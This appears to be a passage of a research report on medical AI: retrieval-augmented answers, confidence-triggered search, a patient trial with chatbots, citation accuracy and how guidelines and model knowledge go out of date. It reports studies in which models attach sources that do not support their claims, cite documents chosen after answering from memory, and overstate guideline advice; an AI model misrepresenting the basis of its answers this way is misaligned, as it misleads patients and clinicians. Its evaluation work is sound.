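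A stronger base model has fewer errors left for retrieval to fix, but it may also be better at using a relevant passage. This could explain why *MRAG* (2026), a study of a biomedical benchmark in English and Chinese, found that larger models benefit more from retrieval, while the Yale-led researchers found that stronger ones benefit less. On rare cases, GPT-5.2 had many errors to fix and was able to use a case report to fix them. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 82%, so retrieval fixed at least 59% of its errors.

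How many errors retrieval can fix depends largely on how likely the corpus is to contain the information a question needs. When Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages only from StatPearls, its accuracy on the BioASQ research questions fell from 74% to about 60%. PubMed abstracts raised it to between 76% and 89%, depending on the search method. StatPearls is a respectable source, but a poor one for finding the results of a particular experiment.

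Many favourable studies test a system on questions written from the corpus it searches. Lewis and colleagues did this with NICE guidelines, and the nearly 8,000 questions in *Healthier LLMs* (2026) come from the same official UK public health guidance that its systems search. These studies fairly test whether a system can use a guideline that covers the question, but patients also ask questions that the corpus doesn't cover.

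Retrieval can help or hurt the same model depending on this fit. In tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy on exams when they used retrieval. In *RAG-X* (2026), which includes questions about clinical guidelines, both did better with retrieval in nearly every comparison.

Distracting passages mostly increase the number of right answers that retrieval spoils. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 100 research questions for which every search method had found passages containing the answer, as judged by a language model. Llama-3.1-70B scored 41% with no documents and 66% with those passages. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, its accuracy fell to 26%. Qwen2.5-72B didn't benefit even from the clean passages, scoring 35% with them and 38% without. The sample is small, but the fall for Llama is too large to dismiss.

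Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but most of the extra ones will be irrelevant. With 16 passages, as in the Yale-led test, a model would typically get three or four useful ones and a dozen distracting ones.

The choice of questions also works against retrieval. Exam writers test established medicine, which textbooks and websites repeat thousands of times, so a strong model usually knows it already. They rarely ask which vaccines a particular health service offers this winter, what one hospital's protocol requires or what a guideline changed last month. A model can't reliably answer such questions from its weights, so a small gain on exams doesn't show that retrieval is useless for them. But the exam results undermine the common assumption that adding search to a good model makes its ordinary medical answers more accurate.

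### Searching only when it helps

If retrieval helps with some questions and harms others, a system could search only when it needs to, which researchers usually call adaptive retrieval. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes several triggers for a search. A simple one is how well known the subject is, because models learn less about rare subjects. FLARE drafts the next sentence of an answer and searches if the model gave any token in it a low probability. Self-RAG trains the model to write special markers that show when to search.

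Many methods start with a trial answer and measure the model's confidence in it. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) uses the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

uncertainty = −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₜ) / t

Here P₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of its answer, and t is the number of tokens. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.16, while one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would keep the first answer and run a search for the second question.

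On general-knowledge questions, answers with higher uncertainty scores were less often correct, so the score was a useful guide. Estimating uncertainty doesn't seem to require elaborate methods. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) cites a comparison of 35 methods in which simple estimates often matched complex systems.

In medicine, confidence-based retrieval seems to fail on the hardest questions. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested it on three sets of 500 questions with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

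| Questions | Accuracy from weights | Change with retrieval | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam | 72.2% | +2.4 points | 0.781 |
| Broader health and biology | 80.8% | −1.4 points | 0.891 |
| Specialist level | 14.8% | +11.2 points | 0.506 |

The model's confidence was reliable on the questions where retrieval made little difference, but uninformative on the specialist questions. Asking it the same question five times didn't help, because it tended to give the same wrong answer each time. Statistical corrections to the confidence scores didn't work either, and the best policy on the specialist questions was to search every time.

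They then asked five much larger models to state their confidence. On the specialist questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.41 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.61 for Qwen3.7-Plus. DeepSeek's confidence also predicted its accuracy poorly on the licensing exam, but that result means little because the model got 96% of the 200 questions right, leaving only eight wrong answers.

She and colleagues conclude that systems for high-stakes medical use should always search unless developers know that the model's confidence is reliable for that kind of question. That is sensible for a model that gets 15% of ten-option questions right, since searching can make few of its right answers wrong. It is less convincing for a model like GPT-5.4, which lost accuracy when the Yale-led researchers gave it passages for every question. For strong models, the subject of the question may be a better guide to when to search than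 the model's confidence. A system could always search when someone asks about a local service, a new drug or a rare disease, however confident the model is in its first answer.

### When people use the chatbot

In all these tests, the model receives a complete question and someone grades its answer, whereas in practice a worried person has to decide what to type and what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that situation with 1,298 adults in the UK.

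Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios describing symptoms at home, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers assigned participants at random to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers, so the trial included a form of retrieval.

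When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the NHS website.

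Web search didn't help users identify more relevant conditions. Command R+, which searched the web, mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2% of its conversations, the highest share of the three models, but its users listed slightly fewer relevant conditions on average than people using GPT-4o or Llama 3.

Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and participants were not good at picking the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

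The trial ran between August and October 2024, and the models are now old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which would help with half of the problem. The participants were also reading about invented symptoms. If they had been ill, they might have paid more attention or been too frightened to think clearly.

Tests without people would not have revealed the gap. Bean and colleagues scored the models on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in some cases the models scored above 80% where participants scored below 20%. They also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

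## Whether the cited source supports the answer

Chatbots that search the web usually put links beside their sentences so that readers can check the claims. A link can fail to serve this purpose in five ways, and the table gives an example of each from an imaginary answer about daily antibiotics for children.

| Question about the citation | Example of failure |
|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link is dead, or nobody ever published the paper |
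| Is it relevant? | The review covers adult women, not children |
| Does it support the statement? | The answer claims that antibiotics halve the risk, but the 2019 Cochrane review it cites found a reduction of a quarter to a third |
| Did the model use it? | The model wrote the sentence from its weights, then attached a page that happened to agree |
| Is it trustworthy? | The page belongs to a company that sells cranberry tablets |

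Opening the link shows whether the source exists, and a glance at the page usually shows whether it is relevant. Checking support takes longer, because the reader has to find the right passage and compare it with the statement. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model used the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, argues that ordinary citation displays often show only whether a source exists, and don't always show that reliably.

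Models that answer from their weights often invent references, and newer ones still get many wrong. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 49.34% of the model's references for American orthopaedic guidelines matched the PubMed record in every detail. A misspelt name counted as an error, so many of the others were probably real papers. But the researchers did not check whether any of them supported the advice, so the share of usable references could be lower than 49%.

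People easily confuse relevance with support. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers the subject, but a Taylor series generally has infinitely many terms. Six language models judged citations like this one, and 263 of their 378 split decisions were about relevance, most often because a source was on the right topic but the claim was wrong.

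### Precision and recall

To measure support, researchers usually break an answer into single statements and calculate two figures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Citation recall is the share of statements that have at least one supporting citation. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses both for medical answers. The example below applies them to an invented answer of five statements.

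| Statement | Cited source | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily antibiotics may prevent some repeat infections. | Cochrane, 2019 | Yes |
| A doctor should review the treatment at least every six months. | NICE | Yes |
| Antibiotics cut the risk by more than half. | Cochrane, 2019 | No |
| The medicine can upset a child's stomach. | None | |
| Drinking enough also helps. | None | |

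Two of the three citations support their statements, so precision is 67%. Two of the five statements have a supporting citation, so recall is 40%. Without the wrong citation, precision would be 100% and recall would still be 40%. A chatbot can therefore get perfect precision by citing very little, which is a reason to distrust any product that reports only precision.

### SourceCheckup

The best-known test of medical citations is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, published in Nature Communications. They tested seven models on 800 questions and compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported,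 and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

The preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers five earlier models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4 wrote each question from a Mayo Clinic page for patients, an UpToDate article for doctors or a post on Reddit's AskDocs forum. The tested model answered and listed its sources. GPT-4 then split the answer into statements and compared every statement with every source. A statement passed if at least one of the answer's sources backed it.

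This is a generous form of citation recall, because a source counted even if the model had attached it to a different sentence. Irrelevant sources did not lower the score.

Using GPT-4 as the judge seems reasonable. Three doctors assessed 284 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported in answers from the version with web search, and agreed that 105 were unsupported.

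That version wrote an average of 6.18 statements per answer, of which 69.4% had support. If the unsupported statements were scattered at random, very few answers would be free of them:

0.694^6.18 ≈ 0.10

54.3% of the answers were fully supported, so the unsupported statements were heavily concentrated in the rest. One cause is that over 20% of the answers gave no source, so every statement in them counted as unsupported. Assuming those answers were of average length, about 87% of the statements in the other answers had support. If the errors were random, about 42% of these other answers would be fully supported, but about 68% were.

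The kind of question probably explains much of the remaining variation in support. Nearly 80% of answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported by their sources, compared with only about 30% of answers to the Reddit questions, which are the closest to what patients type. Unsupported statements tend to cluster in the same answers, which helps a reader with little time. If the first two statements they check are missing from their sources, the others are probably unreliable too.

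An unsupported statement can still be true. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes two unsupported statements. One answer claimed that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its source found no support for treating them as equal. Another recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type, and cited a page that covered only biphasic ones. That dose is standard for monophasic machines, so the advice was probably right, but a reader could not have confirmed it from the cited page.

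### Newer models and search products

Answers drawn from the open web show little sign of better support since then. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are probably the most widely seen example. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and got an overview for 96.4% of them. They used a small model to compare each cited statement with its sources and corrected for that model's errors. They estimated that the sources supported 56.7% of cited statements. Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8% of all statements.

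Together these figures put citation recall below 50%, assuming that the pages the researchers couldn't open were like the rest. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. On high-risk questions, where a poor answer could do more harm, 17.6% of overviews had no sources, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

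Traditional search results often had better sources than the overviews. Only 44.4% of the top five results appeared among the overview's citations. The overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on sources such as the NHS and the Cleveland Clinic. The cited pages scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, which include named authors, references and dates. These criteria cover a page's presentation, so a page could meet them all and still be wrong.

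Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, tested ten search-based models from five companies on 11,200 questions from 28 expert forums, covering subjects from medicine to programming. A language model assessed 761,495 citations and judged that 30.6% misrepresented their source and 27.1% led to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Unsuitable sources were nearly twice as common on high-stakes subjects such as health and finance.

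The models that chose better sources often reported them less accurately. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source for 8.0% of its citations and misrepresented the source in 42.3%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Differences between companies explained 88% to 96% of the variation in quality. Larger models did little better than smaller ones from the same company, which suggests that a chatbot's search engine matters more than the size of its model.

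An answer's wording doesn't show whether the cited source supports it. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations misrepresented the source. Dead links made up 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model.

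Citing research papers is harder still. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested models on unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all the citations were real, but only 37.4% of the real ones fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% led to the wrong paper. The model that judged them read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed any support that appeared only in the full text.

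### Curated documents and tools for doctors

Models do much better when they answer from a few good documents. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to put an exact quote beside every claim, so that a doctor could check it without opening the guideline. For the best models, the quote alone proved the claim 72% to 78% of the time.

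Claude Opus 5 passed for only 37.1%, although it attached an exact quote to 98.0% of its claims. When a claim failed, the quote had usually left out a detail. GLM-5.2, for example, gave dose ranges for two statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, but its quote named the drugs without any doses. A judging model that searched everything Opus 5 had read found full support for 85.1% of Opus 5's claims, compared with about 93% for the best models. Most of the claims therefore had a basis in the guidelines, but the reader couldn't see it from the quotes. In 40 of its 645 quoted claims, Opus 5 gave stronger advice than the quote did, as o4-mini did when it changed NICE's "consider" to "offer".

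Zhang and colleagues wrote their 222 questions from the guidelines and made sure that retrieval worked well, so their test is close to the best case. Most of the models' scores rose when they were asked to make each quote cover every point, but a gap remained.

The most favourable result comes from MIRROR, a system that answers only from a curated collection on hormone disorders. In *Evidence-Grounded Subspecialty Reasoning* (2026), a clinician who had not helped build it checked 60 of its 120 answers to exam-style questions and found that all the citations were accurate. With so small a sample, the true error rate could still be about 5%. The clinician also checked whether the evidence supported the chosen answer, an easier standard to meet than supporting every sentence of an explanation.

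In Feng, Patel and colleagues' *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 American doctors compared answers to 620 real questions without knowing which system had written each answer. They preferred OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all five criteria. Its lead was largest on source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points.

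This result is weak evidence about whether the cited sources support the answers. The 38.8 points come from doctors who saw the answers without their citations, so they were judging the impression the text gave. A smaller group saw the citations and gave similar ratings, but the median doctor took only about two minutes to compare two answers on all five criteria, too little time to read many sources. The doctors also barely agreed about which answers were easier to verify. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys.

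### Did the model use the source?

These tests all measure whether a source supports a statement, but a source can do that without having influenced the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It writes the answer from its weights, then finds a retrieved document that agrees and cites it. They call this post-rationalisation. There is reason to suspect it in health answers too, because GPT-4o drew heavily on its weights in the Yale-led evaluation of medical retrieval.

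To detect post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues asked Command R+, a model designed to cite documents, a question and recorded its answer and citations. They then copied a few words that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage that didn't support the claim, and asked the question again. A model that cites what it reads should ignore the added words, but Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was on a related subject, and in 12% when it came from an unrelated document. These figures cover the runs in which the model repeated its original wording.

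Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found a smaller effect in a stricter repeat with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reported in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They counted only cases in which the citation for that particular claim moved. They also worked out how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. For passages it had previously ignored, the rate was zero. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3% on a fourth set based on web pages.

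In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt. Three versions that developers had trained to search by rewarding correct answers made this mistake about as often.

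The experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation. It doesn't prove that the answer came from the weights, because a model might read the right passage and then label it wrongly. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism behind citations in another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. A name, such as "Uganda", appearing in both the document and the question was an important signal. The model's internal state at the moment it wrote the answer mattered less than they had expected. These were simple one-fact questions, and larger models may work differently.

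A supporting page is useful to a patient who wants to check a claim, even if the model never relied on it. Doctors also write from memory and look up the reference afterwards. But a source chosen because it agrees with the answer won't help correct the answer. If a model answers from its weights that antibiotics more than halve the risk of repeat infections, it could cite the 2006 Cochrane review instead of the 2019 one, which would make an outdated claim look well supported.

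### Pages with no references

An ordinary NHS page would score badly on these tests. It has no references beside its sentences, so its citation recall is zero and its citation precision can't be calculated.

The main difference is who checks the information. A clinician checks an NHS page once for everyone who reads it, while a chatbot may word its answer differently for each person and leaves each of them to check it. Most patients are better off when an institution does the checking, because they lack the time and training to judge a clinical trial.

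But outsiders can test a chatbot's citations much more easily than the NHS website's. Because the models listed their sources, Wu and colleagues could measure how often those sources failed to support the answers. A researcher would have to request the sources for each NHS page before calculating the same figure. The NHS may well do better than any chatbot, but readers have to take that on trust.

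### What readers do with citations

Yun and Bickmore's small survey suggested that readers rarely check chatbot answers. Agnoli and colleagues cite research finding that people who get an AI Overview are less likely to click on ordinary search results and rarely compare the overview with its sources.

Seo and colleagues cite studies in which more citations made an answer seem more credible, whether or not the sources supported it. Zhang and colleagues cite another study, which found that readers often treat a citation as proof. If this holds for health questions, a badly sourced answer with eight links could mislead people more than the same answer with none.

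Checking the sources is also slow. Overviews that cite sources cite an average of 8.5. Reading them at two minutes each would take 17 minutes, while the overview itself, at about 280 words, takes a minute or two to read.

Doctors may check sources more often, but they don't always check whether a source supports the answer. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of American and Dutch doctors, some said that checking references gave them a sense of security. One used Perplexity because it lists its sources, and looked at which ones it had used. That check can show that an answer relies on a marketing blog, but not that it misreports a guideline.

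Putting an exact quote beside each claim, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, would make checking much faster, though readers would still have to compare the two closely. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote beside it confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose, but didn't include the 12-week start.

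## How each approach keeps up with changing medicine

Medical advice goes out of date when new trial results are published, a regulator withdraws a drug or a health service changes what it offers. How soon patients get the new advice depends on whether their answers come from vetted sources or from model weights.

### How institutions revise their pages

The NHS website's content policy commits staff to reviewing every page at least once every three years. Staff also consider new evidence and readers' comments daily and change a page immediately if necessary. In Scotland, NHS inform asks each page's subject expert once a year whether the page is still accurate, and its team reviews the page with the expert after three years. An expert can answer the yearly question from memory, so this check can miss evidence the expert hasn't read.

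Pages on the NHS website can end with the date of their last review and the date their next one is due. The NHS's *Know that a page is up to date*, a guide for web designers, gives the example of a page last reviewed in March 2025 and due for review again in March 2028. The second date lets readers see when a review is overdue. In July 2026, the NHS content policy still gave 14 October 2025 as its next review date, and the NHS page about links to other websites was overdue by almost as long. Both pages explain how the website works, so their missed reviews don't show that its medical pages are overdue.

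Some guideline bodies keep what they call living guidelines, searching continually for new evidence and revising single recommendations as it arrives instead of waiting for a scheduled review. NICE began to run its COVID-19 guidelines this way in March 2020. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) report in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* that staff searched for new studies every week and checked every month whether trials in progress had reported results. Triggers for an update included a relevant new study, a major change in policy or law, a drug's withdrawal and an important safety warning. On average, NICE published or withdrew a recommendation 29 days after the trigger.

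NICE could work this quickly partly because it had a standing panel of experts and reused other organisations' data. Half of the 1,182 recommendations lasted less than 739 days, and half of those on drugs lasted less than 335. The overall figure is a poor guide to how quickly medical evidence changes, because 620 of the recommendations were about organising services and McFarlane and colleagues counted a withdrawn recommendation as expired. The figure for drugs is more useful, and suggests that treatment advice in a fast-moving field can expire within a year, long before a three-year review.

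### How fast advice goes out of date

Most of medicine changes more slowly than COVID-19 treatment did. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*, a research review, describes a study in which Shekelle and colleagues examined 17 guidelines and estimated that 90% were still valid after 3.6 years but half were out of date after 5.8 years. McFarlane and colleagues cite a similar estimate for NICE's guidelines, a median life of five years.

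*Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline* cites research in which about 20% of recommendations were out of date within three years. It also reports that 14 of 35 handbooks for guideline developers recommend updating within two to three years, which developers find hard to do. NICE has taken much longer. *Updated recommendations* compares nine NICE guidelines with the versions they replaced and reports a median gap of 7.2 years. The older versions date from 2003 to 2006, so NICE may be faster now.

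The 20% figure allows a rough estimate of how much advice is outdated under a three-year review cycle. If recommendations expire at a steady rate and nobody corrects them between reviews, the share out of date rises from zero just after a review to 20% just before the next, averaging about 10%. Fewer patient pages would be wrong, because patient pages leave out much of the detail in a guideline.

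Estimates vary for how often new evidence changes the conclusion of a Cochrane review. Vladika and colleagues cite research putting the share at 20% to 30%, but two other studies found much lower shares. French, McDonald and colleagues (2005), in *Investing in updating*, followed 362 Cochrane reviews from 1998 to 2002. Reviewers updated 254 of them, and the conclusion changed in 23, or 9%. Bashir, Surian and Dunn (2018), in *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, followed 682 reviews published in 2010, and reviewers had updated 293 of them by June 2017. Among the 204 updates that pooled results for a main outcome, the conclusion changed in eight, or 4%.

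The dataset that Vladika and colleagues built gives a higher figure than the research they cite. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the answer changed for 512, or 33%. Time explains part of the gap, because their data run from 2000 to January 2024 and each question had an average of 2.85 versions, or 1.85 updates. If every update had a 9% chance of changing the conclusion, the answers to about 16% of the questions would have changed at least once.

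The rest of the gap may come from how the studies defined a change. Vladika and colleagues sorted each conclusion into "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A conclusion such as "may help, but more trials are needed" is close to the border between two of these labels, so modest rewording could count as a new answer. French and colleagues ignored changes in wording that did not affect the substance. For a patient, the lower figures are probably the better guide to how often an update overturns earlier advice.

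The few reviews whose conclusions change matter most, but reviewers were slower to update them. In the study by Bashir and colleagues, the median time to a new search was 48.4 months for these reviews and 32.7 months for the others. Only eight reviews changed conclusions, so the difference could be due to chance. But reviewers also didn't clearly update faster when a relevant new trial appeared within a year.

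Publishers could record the grade of evidence behind each page and review pages with weaker evidence more often. In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues compared Cochrane results before and after new trials were added. High-certainty evidence was stable, while evidence of moderate or lower certainty was more likely to change.

### A simple model of delay

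If an institution reviews a page every T months and nothing else prompts a revision, a change in medicine takes T/2 months on average to reach the page, because it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cycle. With a three-year cycle, the average wait is 18 months and the longest is 36.

Triggers can shorten this a great deal. Suppose staff notice a share q of changes as they happen and publish the new advice d months later, while the other changes wait for the scheduled review. The average is then

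wait = q × d + (1 − q) × T/2

If staff catch 80% of changes and publish each within a month, and the rest wait an average of 18 months for the three-year review, the average wait is at most 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4 months. The 80% is an assumption, and the NHS policy gives no figure. On these numbers, day-to-day updating matters more to readers than the three-year rule.

A retrieval system adds a delay that lasts until it next copies the institution's pages. If it refreshes its index every R months, the added delay averages R/2 months, so a monthly refresh adds about two weeks. A system that reads a live feed adds almost no delay. A corpus that a developer downloads only once, as Lewis and colleagues did with the NICE guidelines in July 2025, falls further behind every month.

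When answers come from a model's weights, a change in medicine has to wait for the next knowledge cutoff and then for the release of the new model. If a developer moves the cutoff forward every M months and releases each model L months after its cutoff, the average delay is M/2 + L. Dates listed by Vladika and colleagues put L at about seven months for GPT-4o and about a year for Llama 3.3.

| Route | Assumptions | Average delay |
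|---|---|---|
| Page with scheduled review only | Review every 36 months | 18 months |
| Page with scheduled review and triggers | 80% of changes caught and published within a month | 4.4 months |
| Living guideline | Weekly search, 29 days to publish | About 1 month |
| Retrieval from a page with triggers | Index refreshed every month | 4.9 months |
| Weights | New cutoff every 12 months, release 7 to 12 months later | 13 to 18 months |

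The delays can add up, because a new trial's findings may have to pass through a Cochrane review, then a NICE guideline, then an NHS page, each with its own cycle. A model can use the findings sooner, because its training text or web search may include the trial itself. This helps when the trial is right, but the early trials of antibiotics for children exaggerated the benefit, and parents would have had a better answer by waiting for larger ones. Institutions also change some pages for political reasons, and a model can pick up those changes just as quickly.

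### What the weights remember

The estimate for weights is optimistic because it assumes a model learns new advice as soon as its training text contains it. Vladika and colleagues tested that assumption with two sets of questions. MedRevQA contains 16,501 questions that GPT-4o mini wrote from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews, each with one of the three answers described above. MedChangeQA contains the 512 questions whose answer changed, and two annotators, one of them a physician, checked and corrected all its answers.

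Eight models answered the questions without any documents. On MedChangeQA, they gave the outdated answer in 32.0% of cases (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3). Picking one of the three answers at random would give the outdated one a third of the time. The models' F1 scores against the latest answers were also about what guessing would produce, at 26 to 35 out of 100. F1 combines how many answers of each kind a model finds with how many it gets wrong.

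Six of the eight models matched the old answers better than the new ones, but by less than five points, and Llama 3.3 matched the new ones better by 7.4 points. The test therefore shows that these models, released between 2023 and early 2025, were unreliable on questions where the evidence had changed, but it is weaker evidence that they preferred old conclusions. However, Vladika and colleagues read many of the models' explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong answer.

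The results on the full set are more persuasive. The models' average score was lower on questions from more recent reviews, and it was lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before. Most of the models had training data running into 2023, so their training cutoffs can't explain a decline that began years earlier.

A better explanation is how often the training text mentions each review. OLMo 2's training text is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review's title appeared in it. The number of mentions fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Older reviews have had more time to accumulate citations, news stories and copies on other websites.

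Old advice stays in the training text and at first outnumbers the new, which adds a further delay. If 1,000 web pages give the old advice and 50 pages a month appear with the new, the new advice would take 20 months to become as common as the old, even if nobody wrote another page with the old advice. Naming the new guideline or its year in a question can help the model draw on the newer text.

The second test does name the guideline and the year. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected successive versions of guidelines from the same organisations and used a model to find recommendations that had changed. They used these to make TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions. Each describes a case and asks what a particular guideline recommends. The options are the current advice, the outdated advice, two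 plausible wrong answers and "I do not know".

GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%. Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at each model's knowledge cutoff. Guan and colleagues, like Vladika and colleagues, suggest that this happens because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text.

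The test itself may also partly explain why there was no drop. A model cannot recall a guideline published after its cutoff, so it must get some of those questions right in other ways. It may know the trials behind the new advice, or it may spot clues in the options. In one sample question, about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the correct option is the longest and most detailed of the four, so a good test-taker could pick it without having read the guideline.

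The models were much worse at recalling what earlier versions of the guidelines said. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to the older guideline's year, accuracy fell to between a quarter and about half of what it had been. They also asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the model agreed with the old advice and with the new. Ideally, its answers would switch in the year of the update. GPT-5 switched at about the right time for 4% of the guidelines and gave irregular answers for 78%, though judging by the percentages, the sample was only 55 guidelines.

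A model can contain the current advice without containing the date it replaced the old advice. That date matters to someone who wants to know whether the treatment they had in 2019 was standard at the time. For the same reason, a model is an unreliable source on how recent its information is.

### Searching for the current version

Search gives a model access to newer documents, but the search has to find the right version. Vladika and colleagues tried a simple method, adding the abstract of the first PubMed result to each MedChangeQA question. This raised the F1 scores of five models by 3 to 16 points, but the best still reached only 42 out of 100. Their search ignored publication dates, so the first result may often have been an old version of the relevant review.

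Guan and colleagues tested two more elaborate systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let a model run several searches in medical databases and on the web. They paired each with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. On questions about current guidelines, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.2 to +5.6 percentage points. The gains were larger for older guidelines, from 2.2 to 14.1 points, probably because the models knew so little about those from their weights.

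In one case, GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 had to find how a Spanish guideline advises doctors to follow up patients after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. The system found the right guideline but answered wrongly. According to the log that Guan and colleagues published, it opened only the guideline's abstract, which does not mention follow-up, so the model may never have read the recommendation. Guan and colleagues instead blame conflicting material from the web search. The full text of a guideline is often harder to get than its abstract, and a reader could not tell from a correct link whether the system had read the full text.

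### Applying a revision

A model given the right passage in its prompt still has to change its advice to match. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this step on its own in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, came out in October 2026 and contains 1,709 changes to recommendations.

They started from the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had collected and kept pairs in which one version directly replaced another. GPT-5 compared the full texts of each pair and listed 1,849 substantive medical changes. In a separate pass, it checked each change against both texts and rejected 140. The remaining 1,709 changes come from 308 guideline updates. The largest group is 541 new recommendations, and the others include changes to a dose, a threshold, the strength of a recommendation or the group of patients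 it covers.

ChronoEvo has three conditions, which differ in what the model receives.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | The old recommendation, a passage from the new guideline, and the years of both | Update the old recommendation |
| Prior only | The old recommendation and its year | Give the current recommendation |
| Closed book | Only the clinical topic | Give the current recommendation |

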